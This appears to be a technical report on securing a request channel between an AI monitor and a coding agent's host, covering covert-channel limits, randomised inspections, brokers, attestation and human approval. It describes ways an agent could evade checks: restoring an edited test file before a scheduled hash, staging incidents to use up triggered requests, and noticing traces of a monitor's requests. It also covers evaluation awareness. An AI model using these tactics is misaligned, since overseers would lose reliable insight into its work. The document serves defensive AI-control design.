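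Operators can instead set a limit on missed deadlines. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way for rival states to check how each other's AI data centres are used. One state sends challenges over a one-way link, and equipment inside the other's data centre checks the records and returns a short verdict. Cankaya notes that a device can leak one bit each time it causes a fault on purpose, and suggests that the two sides agree on a rate of faults above which they become suspicious. If the operators of a request channel investigate after a third missed deadline in a day of 24 requests, the pattern of misses can carry about 11 bits before they step in, instead of 24.

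Cankaya's design also forwards verdicts in batches or at random times, so that their timing reveals nothing. The devices that record network traffic don't attach timestamps, because the last digits could hide data, so the recipients note the time themselves. Timestamps in a collector's log records could hide data in the same way. If they give the time to the nanosecond, a hijacked collector could choose the last six digits freely and hide about 20 bits in every record. Software on the monitor's side can remove those digits.

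### When one bit is enough

In its 1985 guidelines, the US Defense Department classed a covert channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered a maximum below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. One bit per second is 86,400 bits a day, which is 300 times what the hourly request channel in the example can carry, so that channel would be well below the limit.

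*SC-31*, the entry on covert channels in the current US catalogue of security controls, sets no such number. It calls for organisations to identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a web page that reproduces the entry. The control isn't in the standard set for any class of system, even the most sensitive.

A low rate is not necessarily safe, however. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a noiseless channel that slows down as it goes. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four and the fourth eight. After n bits, 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which tends to zero. The channel therefore has zero capacity, yet it delivers a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. A channel that delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero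 capacity.

Capacity describes long messages sent over a long time, but many secrets are short. Moskowitz and Kang propose supplementing it with a "small message criterion", in which designers state how long a message they can tolerate leaking, how quickly, and how accurately. For example, they might accept a leak of ten bits in a week but not in a second.

A single leak can be all that an agent needs. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* classifies a system that can leak something once but cannot repeat the leak as violating noninterference, though not as having a covert channel.

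A hijacked monitor could send the host a 128-bit key in sixteen hours over the hourly request channel, using only valid messages. The agent can learn from a single request for the hash of file 7 that the monitor is interested in the test file. A false report to the monitor that the hash matches takes only one bit, so no practical rate limit can block it.

A bit limit is therefore most useful against long messages, such as a program, a set of instructions or a large stolen file. It also makes the small message criterion easy to check, because designers can calculate the most bits that could pass in an hour. Designers can better protect short secrets, such as passwords, by giving the monitor no access to them, so that it cannot leak them.

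### Limiting bandwidth physically

All these calculations hold only if the request channel is the only path. An agent that shares hardware or a power supply with its monitor may have other paths. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys such paths under the kind of international agreement that Cankaya has in mind, where inspectors would watch the official network cables of an AI data centre and the owner might try to send data by other routes.

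In demonstrations listed by the survey, researchers used only ordinary memory chips to send 300,000 bits per second by radio at very close range, and 100,000 through a concrete wall. Others used special equipment to send 17 million bits per second through a steel plate as ultrasound. Software that only varied a processor's power consumption sent about 1,000 bits per second along a power line. The power-line channel would need a receiver on the same line, but it could carry 300,000 times as much as the hourly request channel.

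MIRI aims to limit all of this to a total of a few thousand bits per second, rather than stop it entirely, because that makes the defences much cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than three years.

The calculation rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem. For a signal that uses a range of frequencies B, with signal power S and noise power N, the capacity is:

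C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

An inspector can therefore lower the capacity by weakening the signal or by adding noise. Metal enclosures and filters on power cables weaken it. Jammers add noise that the data centre's owner cannot predict. Sensors and surprise inspections force a cheat to keep the signal faint. To hold a band of one billion hertz to 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. (In this formula B is the bandwidth and C the capacity. Moskowitz and Kang criticise the 1985 guidelines for using the first word to mean the second.)

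MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. This early estimate comes from three weeks of research and leaves out guards and inspections. Nobody has built the system, and MIRI says the parties to an agreement would probably want to build and attack a prototype first.

MIRI's limit also has a different aim from that of a request channel. It protects something very large, whereas a 128-bit key gets out in about a fortieth of a second at 5,000 bits per second. The limit also assumes an opponent who stops if there is a serious risk of being caught, and an AI agent may not care about being caught in the same way. The useful lesson is to put the monitor on separate hardware with a separate power supply, because a limit of 288 bits a day does little to protect the monitor if the agent can reach it some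 other way.

### What tight limits cost

Tight limits slow down an investigation, especially when each question depends on the last answer. Suppose the monitor needs to hash the test file, then see the relevant log segment, then list the processes. With hourly slots, the first request waits half an hour on average and each of the others waits another hour, so the third is sent about two and a half hours after the suspicion arose. A coding agent could rewrite the test, run a background program and delete that program in a few minutes. With a slot every minute, the third request would be sent after about two and a half minutes.

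Large gaps in the records take longer to fill. If the monitor has lost 600 records, it needs to request at least ten log segments, and hourly slots would spread those requests over most of a working day.

Random noise is a poor alternative to slots. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database where a change goes through only if every user's system agrees to it, so a user can send signals by refusing. The database could hide those signals among random refusals. But if there are fifteen users and each one's system randomly refuses 10% of the time, an honest change needs about five attempts on average, and at 35% it needs about 640. Similarly, a request channel that dropped messages at random would sometimes lose urgent ones, whereas a slot has a known time.

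Broad procedures, which the fixed vocabulary may need anyway, also make slow slots less of a problem. For example, one code could return the file hashes, the process list and the latest log segment, which would otherwise take three requests.

Operators can also pause the agent through the separate shutdown path while the monitor waits for its slot. This is probably the best choice for a single high-risk test, where an hour's pause does little harm. It would be too disruptive for thousands of agents in daily use, where most suspicions turn out to be unfounded. Slots every minute with a small daily budget seem more practical for those agents. A person could grant extra requests in an emergency. Ten more would add about 83 bits for their contents, plus a little for the choice of slots, which is acceptable if a serious suspicion would otherwise go unexamined until the next day.

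## When requests are sent and what they reveal

Even with limits on rate and size, a monitor can send requests on a fixed schedule, at random, or in response to something it has observed. The choice affects whether an agent can cause, prevent or predict a request, and what the agent learns if it notices one.

| | Fixed schedule | Random draw | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent cause a request? | No | No | Yes, by setting off the trigger |
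| Can it prevent one? | No | No | Yes, by avoiding the trigger or using up the budget |
| Can it predict one? | Yes, once it knows the schedule | Only how often requests come | Partly, once it has worked out the trigger |
| What does it learn from one? | Nothing new | Which item the software drew | That something it did attracted attention |

The table covers only the sending of requests. An agent may be able to prevent the answer under any of these rules, for instance by overloading the host, but the monitor's side would then record a missed deadline.

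### Schedules an agent can work around

Suppose the monitor requests the hash of the test file every midnight. The coding agent can rewrite the test at 00:05, work against the easier version all day and restore the original at 23:55, so every hash will match.

Picking the hour at random makes this riskier, but hourly slots still leave a smaller gap. If every message leaves exactly on the hour, the agent can edit the file at five past and restore it at five to. Software outside the monitor can close most of this gap by also picking the minute at random. But an agent that notices the message for the two o'clock hour at 2:10 can still predict that no other will come before 3:00.

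To remove even that clue, the software could give every minute an independent 1-in-60 chance of carrying a message. This averages one an hour, and past messages don't help predict when the next will come. However, about 5% of three-hour periods would have no message, so an urgent request might have to wait that long.

Ordinary software should draw the random numbers from a source that neither the agent nor the monitor's language model can predict or influence. If the software derived them from the time of day, an agent that knew the program could calculate every random request in advance.

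### Why unpredictable checks deter

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first for arms control. In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether an inspectee is following rules that the inspectee may gain by breaking. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the inspector's aims as deterring violations and, if one happens anyway, detecting it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications that include auditing and environmental surveillance.

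In a classic version by Dresher, the inspector has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods, and the inspectee can count the visits so far. An inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period, which ends the game. If the inspectee knew when inspections were coming, it would comply in those periods, making the inspections useless, and break the rules in the others. Both sides therefore do best to randomise.

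Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends this game to several violations and derives the best probability of inspecting in the next period:

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

where

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is the penalty for a caught violation, as a multiple of the reward for a successful one. If b is 0, being caught only ends the game, and the formula reduces to p = m/n. Every possible set of m periods is then equally likely to be the set checked. With 12 checks in 24 periods, the probability of a check in the first period is 1/2. In the second period, it is 11/23 if the first had a check and 12/23 if it didn't.

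The best probability does not depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with, which helps because a monitor cannot determine either number.

The formula also shows how often the checks run out before the day ends. If all sets of 12 slots are equally likely, the last slot goes unchecked on half of all days, and an agent that has counted 12 checks knows it won't be checked again before midnight. With a penalty equal to the reward (b = 1), the probability of a check in the first slot falls to 43%, because the inspector saves more checks for later. The checks then run out before the last slot on only about 14% of days.

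The inspector does better still by announcing the rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* considers an inspector who commits to the same probabilities, using something like a roulette wheel that the inspectee can verify. The inspectee then breaks the rules only after the inspections have run out. Suppose b is 1 and a caught violation causes the inspector half the loss of an undetected one. With 12 inspections in 24 slots, von Stengel's formulas imply that commitment cuts the inspector's expected loss by about 81%.

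Operators who want to deter an agent therefore don't need to hide that they send random requests, or how often, as long as they keep the individual draws secret. Such openness suits daily use better than a test before release, where Lu's silent monitoring is meant to show how an agent behaves when nothing deters it.

The theory assumes an inspectee that weighs gains against penalties, which an AI agent may not do reliably. The operators' main penalty is to end the run, which is a weak deterrent if the agent has nearly finished. The theory also assumes that an inspection never misses a violation, but a false answer from the collector could hide one.

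Operators can avoid running out of checks by setting a frequency instead of a fixed number, an extension that von Stengel mentions. If software tosses a coin for each of the 24 slots, it usually makes between 7 and 17 checks a day, and the agent never knows that the day's last check has passed.

### Dummy requests

An agent that can observe the host's network connection may learn something just from the presence of a message. Dummy requests prevent this by keeping the traffic constant. Code 0 already fills every empty slot, so it serves as the dummy request against an observer outside the collector.

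The messages must also be encrypted so that the observer can't read the code. Many encryption methods require a number that never repeats under the same key. The sequence number can be that number, so the message still needs no random field.

These dummies don't fool an agent that can observe the collector, because the collector does nothing after code 0 but reads a file after code 2. A better dummy is a genuine request that software picks at random. The collector then does real work in every slot, and the answers provide extra spot checks.

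Dummy requests may not hide what triggered a real one. Suppose the agent edits file 7 and the next request is for the hash of file 7. If dummy requests pick evenly from fifty files, a dummy would pick file 7 only 2% of the time. An agent that had thought it 50% likely that editing a file always triggers a request for its hash would now be about 98% sure. The monitor could remove this clue by asking for all fifty hashes in every slot, but each answer would then be 1,600 bytes instead of 32.

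Longer logs are harder to disguise. Software could raise the logging level at random times as well, but this would use more storage.

### Twelve random and twelve triggered requests

A channel can combine the two kinds of request. Suppose it has 24 hourly slots, twelve for random requests and twelve for triggered ones. For each pair of hours, software randomly assigns one hour to each kind, so the agent cannot tell them apart by the time of day. A triggered request waits at most three hours if no others are ahead of it. If no triggered request is waiting, the software fills the slot reserved for one with another random request.

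An agent can use up the triggered half by staging twelve incidents. If it then does something harmful, the monitor may have no triggered slot left until the next day. But the agent cannot use up the random half, because nothing it does affects those draws.

Staging also leaves twelve suspicious events in the telemetry, which the monitor can report to its operators. A limit of three requests a day for each trigger would make the tactic harder, since repeatedly saving the test file would use only three slots. The agent would need to find at least four triggers to exhaust the budget.

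Now suppose the random half asks for 12 of the 256 log segments each day, and the monitor compares them with the copies it received earlier. A difference would show that one of the copies had changed. The chance that the software picks a particular segment on a given day is 12/256, or about 4.7%. Over 30 days, the chance that it picks the segment at least once is:

1 − (1 − 12/256)³⁰ ≈ 76%

This calculation assumes that each day's draw is independent. If the software picked the same twelve segments every day, the chance would stay at 4.7% however long the run lasted. If it worked through all 256 without repeats, it would reach every segment by day 22, but an agent that noticed the requests would know which segments were safe to alter until the next round.

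The segment must also remain available for the whole month. In the example format, the index covers only the latest 256 segments, or 15,360 records. If an agent writes more than about 512 records a day, an altered segment will go out of range before the 30 days are over. At 15,360 records a day, the segment is available for only one day, and the chance of a check falls back to 4.7%. For a busy agent, the random half would work better if it hashed files, which stay on the list throughout the run. Hashing 12 of the 50 files each day would give each file a 24% chance of being checked per day, and about a 94% chance over ten days.

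Random requests are therefore weak against a single quick change but much better against widespread tampering. If the agent alters ten of the 256 segments, random requests have about a 39% chance of picking at least one of them on the first day. If 1,000 agents on different hosts each alter one segment, the monitors can expect to pick about 47 of the altered segments on the first day. Operators of a large fleet could reasonably give random requests more than half of the slots, while someone running a single high-risk test needs more triggered requests.

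### Remote attestation as a precedent

Computer security already has a widely used method called remote attestation, in which one machine, the verifier, sends another, the attester, a request to prove what software it is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general design for this in 2023, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). The design assumes that the part of the attester that takes measurements is isolated from the part it measures. Otherwise the measured software could forge evidence about itself, as an agent could if it controlled the collector.

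Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft IETF standard, describe the usual exchange, known as challenge-response:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could practically guess, and may specify which facts it wants.
2. The attester collects those facts, such as details of the firmware it started with.
3. It signs the facts and the nonce together with a secret key.
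4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the facts with the values it expects.

The nonce prevents the attester from reusing an old answer. Current attestation technology commonly relies on nonces for this, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026).

The sequence numbers in the example message cannot replace a nonce here, because anyone can predict them. Suppose a protected chip on the host signs the collector's answers. An agent might get the chip to sign answers for all of tomorrow's sequence numbers while the test file is intact, then edit the file and send the signed answers one at a time. A nonce would stop this, but like the tag, it should come from software outside the monitor.

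The IETF points out that a correct nonce shows only that the attester signed the facts after the verifier created the nonce. The attester may have measured them long before, and its state may change immediately afterwards. For the test file, the collector has to compute a new hash after each request instead of returning a stored one.

Challenge-response also reveals when the verifier is checking and, if the verifier requests particular facts, what it is checking for. Birkholz and colleagues describe a one-way alternative in which the verifier sends the attester nothing. A trusted third party, the handle distributor, regularly sends signed timestamps to both the attester and the verifier. The attester includes the latest timestamp in its evidence, which it sends without waiting for a request. The verifier can then tell that the evidence is newer than the timestamp.

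A monitor behind a data diode could use this method. The host would need an incoming connection from the distributor, but it would carry only timestamps, which reveal nothing about the monitor's suspicions. The monitor would have good evidence that the collector was still working, so it would no longer need a request channel to check this. The method would not let the monitor recover a missing log segment or look more closely at something odd.

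The one-way method also depends on prompt delivery. The IETF warns that an attacker who delays the distributor's messages may trick a verifier into accepting old evidence as fresh, even if someone has taken over the attester since. Numbering the messages reveals lost or reordered ones but doesn't prevent this attack. With challenge-response, the verifier knows when it sent the nonce and can reject an answer that takes too long.

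One rule from the draft would help against the agent that restores the test file before midnight. When the attester sends only updates, it must report every change it has detected since its last update, even if a value has since changed back. A collector that followed this rule would report both the edit and the restoration if it detected them.

The draft also allows the verifier to subscribe once and then receive a stream of evidence. A monitor that subscribed before the run would reveal what evidence it requested, but nothing about its later suspicions.

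Attestation shows which software a machine is running, but a monitor mostly needs to know what an agent does with that software. For example, an agent can rewrite a test using an approved text editor. Attestation is more useful for checking the collector itself, because altering the collector would change the measurements as long as the part that takes them was intact.

### Whether an agent would notice

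An agent can learn from a request only if it notices the request. The closest evidence concerns a different ability, evaluation awareness, which lets a model recognise that someone is testing it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 language models to tell the two apart, using up to five questions chosen for each model. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than that developer's older ones.

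The scores depend partly on the method. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to eight percentage points. The models' ratings also depended on which system had written the transcript. This explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings of transcripts from real use, and Li and colleagues corrected for part of the effect.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite two reports of unprompted awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These figures probably understate awareness, because a model may recognise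 a test without writing that down. Other researchers changed the internal signals linked to awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed too, which suggests that awareness can affect what a model does.

None of these results measures whether an agent notices a monitor's requests. *EvalDetectBench* gave models the relevant text and asked them about it directly. A request to the collector never enters the agent's input, so the agent would have to find traces of it on the host, such as the time a program last read a file.

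An agent may behave better if it knows it is subject to random checks, which is what operators want in daily use. But if it notices a particular request, it may restore a file in time to pass the check or work out what the monitor suspects.

Researchers could measure this second kind of awareness with a similar method. They could run the same tasks with requests in randomly chosen slots, give a model everything the agent could observe on the host, and ask it which slots contained a request. A score near 50% would suggest that the requests were well hidden from that model. They should also compare the agent's behavior after slots with and without a request, because the agent might react to a trace without mentioning it.

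## A broker hosted apart from both systems

The design so far relies on software that neither the agent nor the monitor's language model can change. This software fills empty slots with code 0, draws the random requests, enforces the daily budget, and adds the sequence number and tag to each message. A broker is a separate machine between the monitor and the monitored host that runs this software.

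### One request, step by step

Suppose the coding agent has saved the test file and the monitor wants its hash. The channel has a slot every minute and a budget of 24 real requests a day. The request goes through seven steps:

1. The monitor sends the broker two bytes over a one-way link. They contain code 2, index 7 and four spare bits that must be zero.
2. The broker parses the message. It refuses anything that isn't exactly two bytes long or that has a spare bit set to 1.
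3. It looks up code 2 in its own copy of the vocabulary and confirms that the code permits an index of 7.
4. It checks that some of the day's budget remains.
5. If the vocabulary marks the code as needing approval, the broker waits for a person to decide. A hash request might go straight through, while a request to change the logging level might not.
6. It subtracts one from the budget and writes the request to its log. If it can't write the entry, it doesn't send the request.
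7. At the next slot, it builds a new 22-byte message with that slot's sequence number and a tag, encrypts it and sends it to the collector over another one-way link.

The broker writes the log entry before it sends the message. If it crashes between the two steps, the log will show a request that was never sent, which is better than sending a request with no record.

The answer comes back over the telemetry link and never passes through the broker. The software that checks answers on the monitor's side still needs a record of what the broker sent, including random requests the monitor didn't choose. The broker can send it a copy of each code, index and sequence number over a third one-way link.

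### Rebuilding the message instead of forwarding it

A broker that rebuilds the monitor's message, instead of checking and forwarding the original, copies only the numbers 2 and 7 and discards everything else. This matters because a message often contains more than the part a program checks. An Ethernet frame, the unit in which most local networks carry data, holds at least 46 bytes, so a two-byte request leaves 44 bytes of padding. A hijacked monitor could hide 44 characters of text there.

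Rebuilding also reduces the risk that the broker and the collector interpret a message differently. Because the broker writes the message itself, each request reaches the collector in one standard form, and engineers can test that the collector interprets all 312 requests correctly. A hijacked monitor can still convey information by choosing among valid requests, so the rate limits are still necessary.

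Governments have used this method for decades in cross-domain guards, devices that control what passes between networks with different levels of trust, such as a secret military network and the internet. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes the larger systems built around these guards. These systems block everything by default and pass only data that fits rules set in advance. They end each incoming connection and start a new one on the other side, so the original traffic never crosses. Some designs put an intermediate zone between two data diodes, called a "diode sandwich". The broker sits in such a zone.

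Guards' work is harder because they often have to handle complicated files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends converting such files to another format, which preserves the information but changes the underlying bytes. It warns that this only reduces the amount of hidden data that can get through, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in a complex file. A two-byte request avoids most of this difficulty.

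### Why the broker accepts nothing from the host

An agent that takes over the collector can send anything the collector can. If the broker accepted acknowledgements or answers from the host, the agent could attack the software that receives them. If the link from the broker to the host is one-way, the agent can reach the broker only by influencing which two bytes the monitor sends.

Some official advice seems to favour the opposite arrangement. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worked with agencies from six other countries on *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers the computers that run industrial equipment. It recommends that the industrial network start every connection itself, so that outsiders find no open port to attack. In a request channel, the collector would therefore regularly contact the broker to ask for new requests. But here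 the broker needs protection from the host, and every such contact would give a hijacked collector a chance to attack the broker.

The drawback is that the broker gets no confirmation that a message arrived. If no answer comes, the monitor has to repeat the request and use up more of its budget.

The broker also needs a clock that the agent cannot reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists timekeeping among the supporting systems that an attacker might use to disrupt a guard. If the broker took the time from a server on the agent's network, the agent could change the time to bring slots forward or make the collector reject every sequence number.

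### The broker does not protect the monitor from answers

The NCSC's guidance also warns against a design with one data diode in each direction, in which software on the more trusted side processes untrusted content and manages the two-way exchange. The NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", a common design that people should avoid. A channel in which the monitor reads answers and then chooses its next request closely fits that description.

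The broker limits what a hijacked monitor can send, but an answer from the watched system can still hijack the monitor. To guard against that, the NCSC expects at least a hardware check of the structure of untrusted content before any software parses it.

The NCSC's earlier pattern for importing data suggests how. Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, summarises the idea as "transform and verify". In its product, software converts a file to a suitable form, and a chip with configurable circuits verifies the result. For a request channel, the collector could convert log text into fixed-length records containing only ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. A chip on the monitor's side would check the length and the characters. If an agent took over the collector and skipped the conversion, the chip would reject the answer. The chip would still pass a misleading sentence in plain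 English, so the monitor would also need a quarantined reader.

The NCSC is now phasing out its separate patterns for importing and exporting data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. Its new guidance treats cross-domain security as a pipeline, a series of functions that build confidence in data as it moves. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says this is "not just a single appliance which sits between two networks". An older set of 13 principles also divided the problem by type of attack, as UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports. By either standard, a broker on the request path would not be enough without checks on the answers.

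### Three places to put the checks

Designers could run the same checks inside the monitor, on the monitored host or on a third machine. The choice determines what an attacker gains by capturing the machine that runs the checks.

| Where the checks run | What an attacker gains by capturing that machine | What the checks share with other software |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The secret key, the monitor's suspicions and the power to send any message at any rate | The operating system, passwords and administrators of a program that reads the agent's text |
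| Monitored host | A view of every request, and the power to ignore limits and falsify answers | The operating system and administrators of the machine where the agent works |
| Third machine | The secret key, a view of every request, and the power to forge or block requests | Nothing, if operators keep it separate |

Putting the checks in the monitor is easiest, but one successful attack can then compromise both the monitor and the checks. If a malformed process name lets the agent take over the monitor's parser, the agent may also be able to rewrite the checks. Running them under a separate user account makes this harder, but an operating system flaw could still expose them.

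Checks on the monitored host come too late to stop a hijacked monitor from delivering hidden data, and an agent that breaks out of its container may be able to switch the checks off. The collector should still recheck every request, because this limits the damage if someone takes over the broker.

If the broker runs on a third machine, an attacker who captures it gets neither the telemetry nor the monitor's reports to its operators. The attacker could send the collector any request, but the collector would still reject everything outside the 312 valid forms. The most harmful valid request is probably the one that lowers the logging level. Designers can prevent this by making the run's starting level the lowest one on the list.

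A third machine helps much less if it is separate in name only. If the broker and the agent's host are virtual machines in the same cloud account, anyone with the account's password controls both. A coding agent might find that password in a configuration file. If the agent can edit the repository that holds the broker's source code, the agent's changes reach the broker with the next update. Two machines with the same operating system may have the same security flaw, and a shared login service lets an intruder move from one to the other.

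Official guidance addresses several of these risks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that no single person be able to alter a cross-domain system from end to end, so different people should administer the firewalls, the central components and the audit records. For larger systems, it also recommends using a variety of operating systems and software. The NCSC advises managing a system only from a device trusted at least as much as the system itself. Under that rule, nobody should administer the broker from the agent's host or from the monitor, which continually reads untrusted text.

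The NCSC also wants monitoring systems to "observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". A vocabulary of information requests fits this rule well, except for the code that changes the logging level. Lu, who cites Australian guidance on securing AI testing environments, similarly places the monitor and its stored evidence outside the agents' sandbox, but within an outer boundary that also encloses the sandbox.

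### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes separating an AI model from its overseer inside the computer. A hypervisor is software that runs other programs in virtual machines and controls what they can reach. It usually shares a processor with those programs, and traces left in the shared parts can leak information about the hypervisor. Guillotine, a hypervisor for AI models that may be malicious, would run on its own processor cores and have its own memory, with no physical connection between that memory and the model's cores.

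To use a device such as a network card, the model writes a request in shared memory and sends an interrupt signal to a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself and puts the result in shared memory. Hardware limits the rate of interrupts so the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor. The hypervisor can also pause the model's cores, read or change their memory, and run them one instruction at a time.

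This would give a monitor a better source of answers than a collector on the agent's host. For example, the hypervisor could list the running programs by pausing the cores and reading their memory from outside. Even an agent that had taken over the collector would have to hide a program in the memory itself to falsify the list.

However, Guillotine has more trusted components than the broker arrangement. Its hypervisor has to accept a message from the model every time the model uses a device, whereas the broker accepts no messages from the model. Its trusted software also includes the misbehaviour detector, and Mickens and colleagues do not specify how this detector works. If it were a language model, the monitored model's text might mislead it, and it could then wrongly change the level of isolation. A broker can limit what the monitor sends even if the monitor is hijacked.

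Guillotine has six levels of isolation, ranging from normal operation, through cutting the model off from all devices, to destroying the hardware by fire or flooding. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot relax it. Seven administrators control the system. Five must agree to relax the isolation, while three are enough to tighten it. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators either to loosen its restrictions or to prevent the others from tightening them.

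A broker could use the same asymmetry, so that one operator can close the request channel but several must agree to raise its budget. Guillotine is only a proposal. It would need new processor designs, and Mickens and colleagues report no working version or tests.

### When the monitored party signs the rules

In some arrangements, the monitored party also has a say in what the monitor may examine. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, an ICML 2026 proposal, deals with AI companies that check their customers' chats for signs of harm. The companies could use the same tools for surveillance, and customers have no technical way to verify what a company looks for.

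Under the proposed protocol, the company and the customer sign a plan that sets the scope of the monitoring. An open-source language model carries out the plan inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. The model never evaluates queries outside the plan, and both sides must sign again to change the scope. A customer whose contract forbids the company from keeping the customer's data can then verify that the monitoring stays within the plan, while the company still gets the results it needs.

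This makes sense when the monitored party is a human organisation with a legitimate interest in privacy. Giving the same right to an AI system that its operators distrust would be a mistake, because the system would see the full scope in advance and could refuse to sign any request that might expose it.

A request channel could still use joint signatures if people provide both. Suppose an outside firm runs the monitor for the company that owns the coding agent. The company's staff could sign the vocabulary so that the firm cannot request records about customers. The broker would then accept a new vocabulary only with signatures from both organisations. Joint signatures limit what the monitor may examine, but they don't stop the agent's text from misleading it.

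### The broker as a target

A broker adds another machine for attackers to target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats attacks on a cross-domain system's defences as a separate class of threat. But without a broker, the monitor or the host would have to hold the secret key and the power to send requests. The broker moves both from a machine that handles large amounts of the agent's text to one that reads two bytes at a time.

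This advantage depends on keeping the broker simple. It needs no language model, web server or general-purpose parser. Its checks might fit on a chip like the one that verifies answers, which would remove software from that step.

Engineers can also test the main decision exhaustively. The two-byte input has 65,536 possible values. If the budget ranges from 0 to 24 and the broker holds at most one waiting request, the broker has 25 × 313 = 7,825 possible states, which makes about 513 million combinations of input and state. A test program that tried 100,000 a second would finish in about an hour and a half. Any longer queue has to stay on the monitor's side to keep the number this low. The count leaves out the clock, the random draws and the approval step, which need their own tests.

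Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can cover sequences of events too numerous to test. Mickens and colleagues recommend it for Guillotine's hypervisor and cite seL4 and mC2, two projects that proved the absence of faults such as buffer overflows and functions that never finish. They acknowledge that such proofs take a lot of work, but a broker should need far less than a hypervisor. A useful proof would show that every message the broker sends is one of the 312 valid forms and that it never sends more than one per slot. The proof would not show that the vocabulary is sensible or that an administrator loaded the right one.

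The broker should refuse requests when something goes wrong. If its log is full, its copy of the vocabulary fails a check, or the monitor sends an invalid message, it should stop sending until a person has investigated. Ordinary software packs the two bytes, so a working monitor never sends a code that isn't on the list, and even one such message suggests a fault or a hijacking. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends in its security manual that organisations quarantine imported data that fails a check until someone has reviewed it. The broker can likewise keep the first invalid message in each slot as evidence and only count the rest, so a flood of them can't fill its disk.

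If the budget returned to 24 whenever the broker restarted, a hijacked monitor that found a way to crash the broker could send unlimited requests. The broker should therefore save the count before each message, or restart with a budget of zero and wait for an operator.

The drawback of refusing is that anyone who can make the broker fail can block the monitor's requests. The telemetry link keeps working, so the monitor is no worse off than one that sends no requests. The NCSC similarly suggests that a site under attack may be able to keep its data diodes running while it cuts other connections. But an agent that detects the empty slots may infer that nobody can check its files. In a single high-risk test, operators should probably pause the agent until the broker works again. For routine work, an alert and closer attention to the telemetry may be enough.

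Giving each of thousands of agents its own broker would be expensive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that running a cross-domain system securely is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of similar size. Operators could instead share one broker among many hosts, with a different key for each. Because the broker accepts nothing from any host, one agent could not use it directly to attack another agent's host. But anyone who took over the broker could send valid requests to every host at once, and if the broker failed, every host would lose its request channel. Operators of a large fleet might reasonably run several brokers, each serving a few hundred hosts, and keep a dedicated one for any agent whose abilities they have not yet tested.

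## Human approval of requests

The broker sends some requests immediately and holds others until a person approves or rejects them. A person can consider questions that a list of permitted values can't settle, such as whether a suspicion justifies copying customers' data. But people who approve requests all day may stop reading them, so designers have to choose carefully which requests reach a person.

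### Which requests need a person

The main official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers agents' own actions, but much of it also applies to a monitor's requests. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having a person approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.

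The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs approval. In a request channel, the monitor shouldn't decide either, because the agent's text may have misled it. Before the run, people should mark which codes in the vocabulary need approval.

Operators can approve most codes as a class, by agreeing to each code once before the run. The broker then sends any valid request with that code while the budget lasts. The table applies this to the coding example and to two additions discussed earlier, a full copy of the host and a larger budget.

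| Request | Approval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the collector is alive | As a class | Changes nothing |
| Hash a listed file | As a class | Reads one file and returns 32 bytes |
| List processes | As a class | Changes nothing, and software can simplify the answer |
| Re-send a log segment | As a class | The monitor should already have these records |
| Change the logging level | One person | Can fill the disk, or undo an earlier change |
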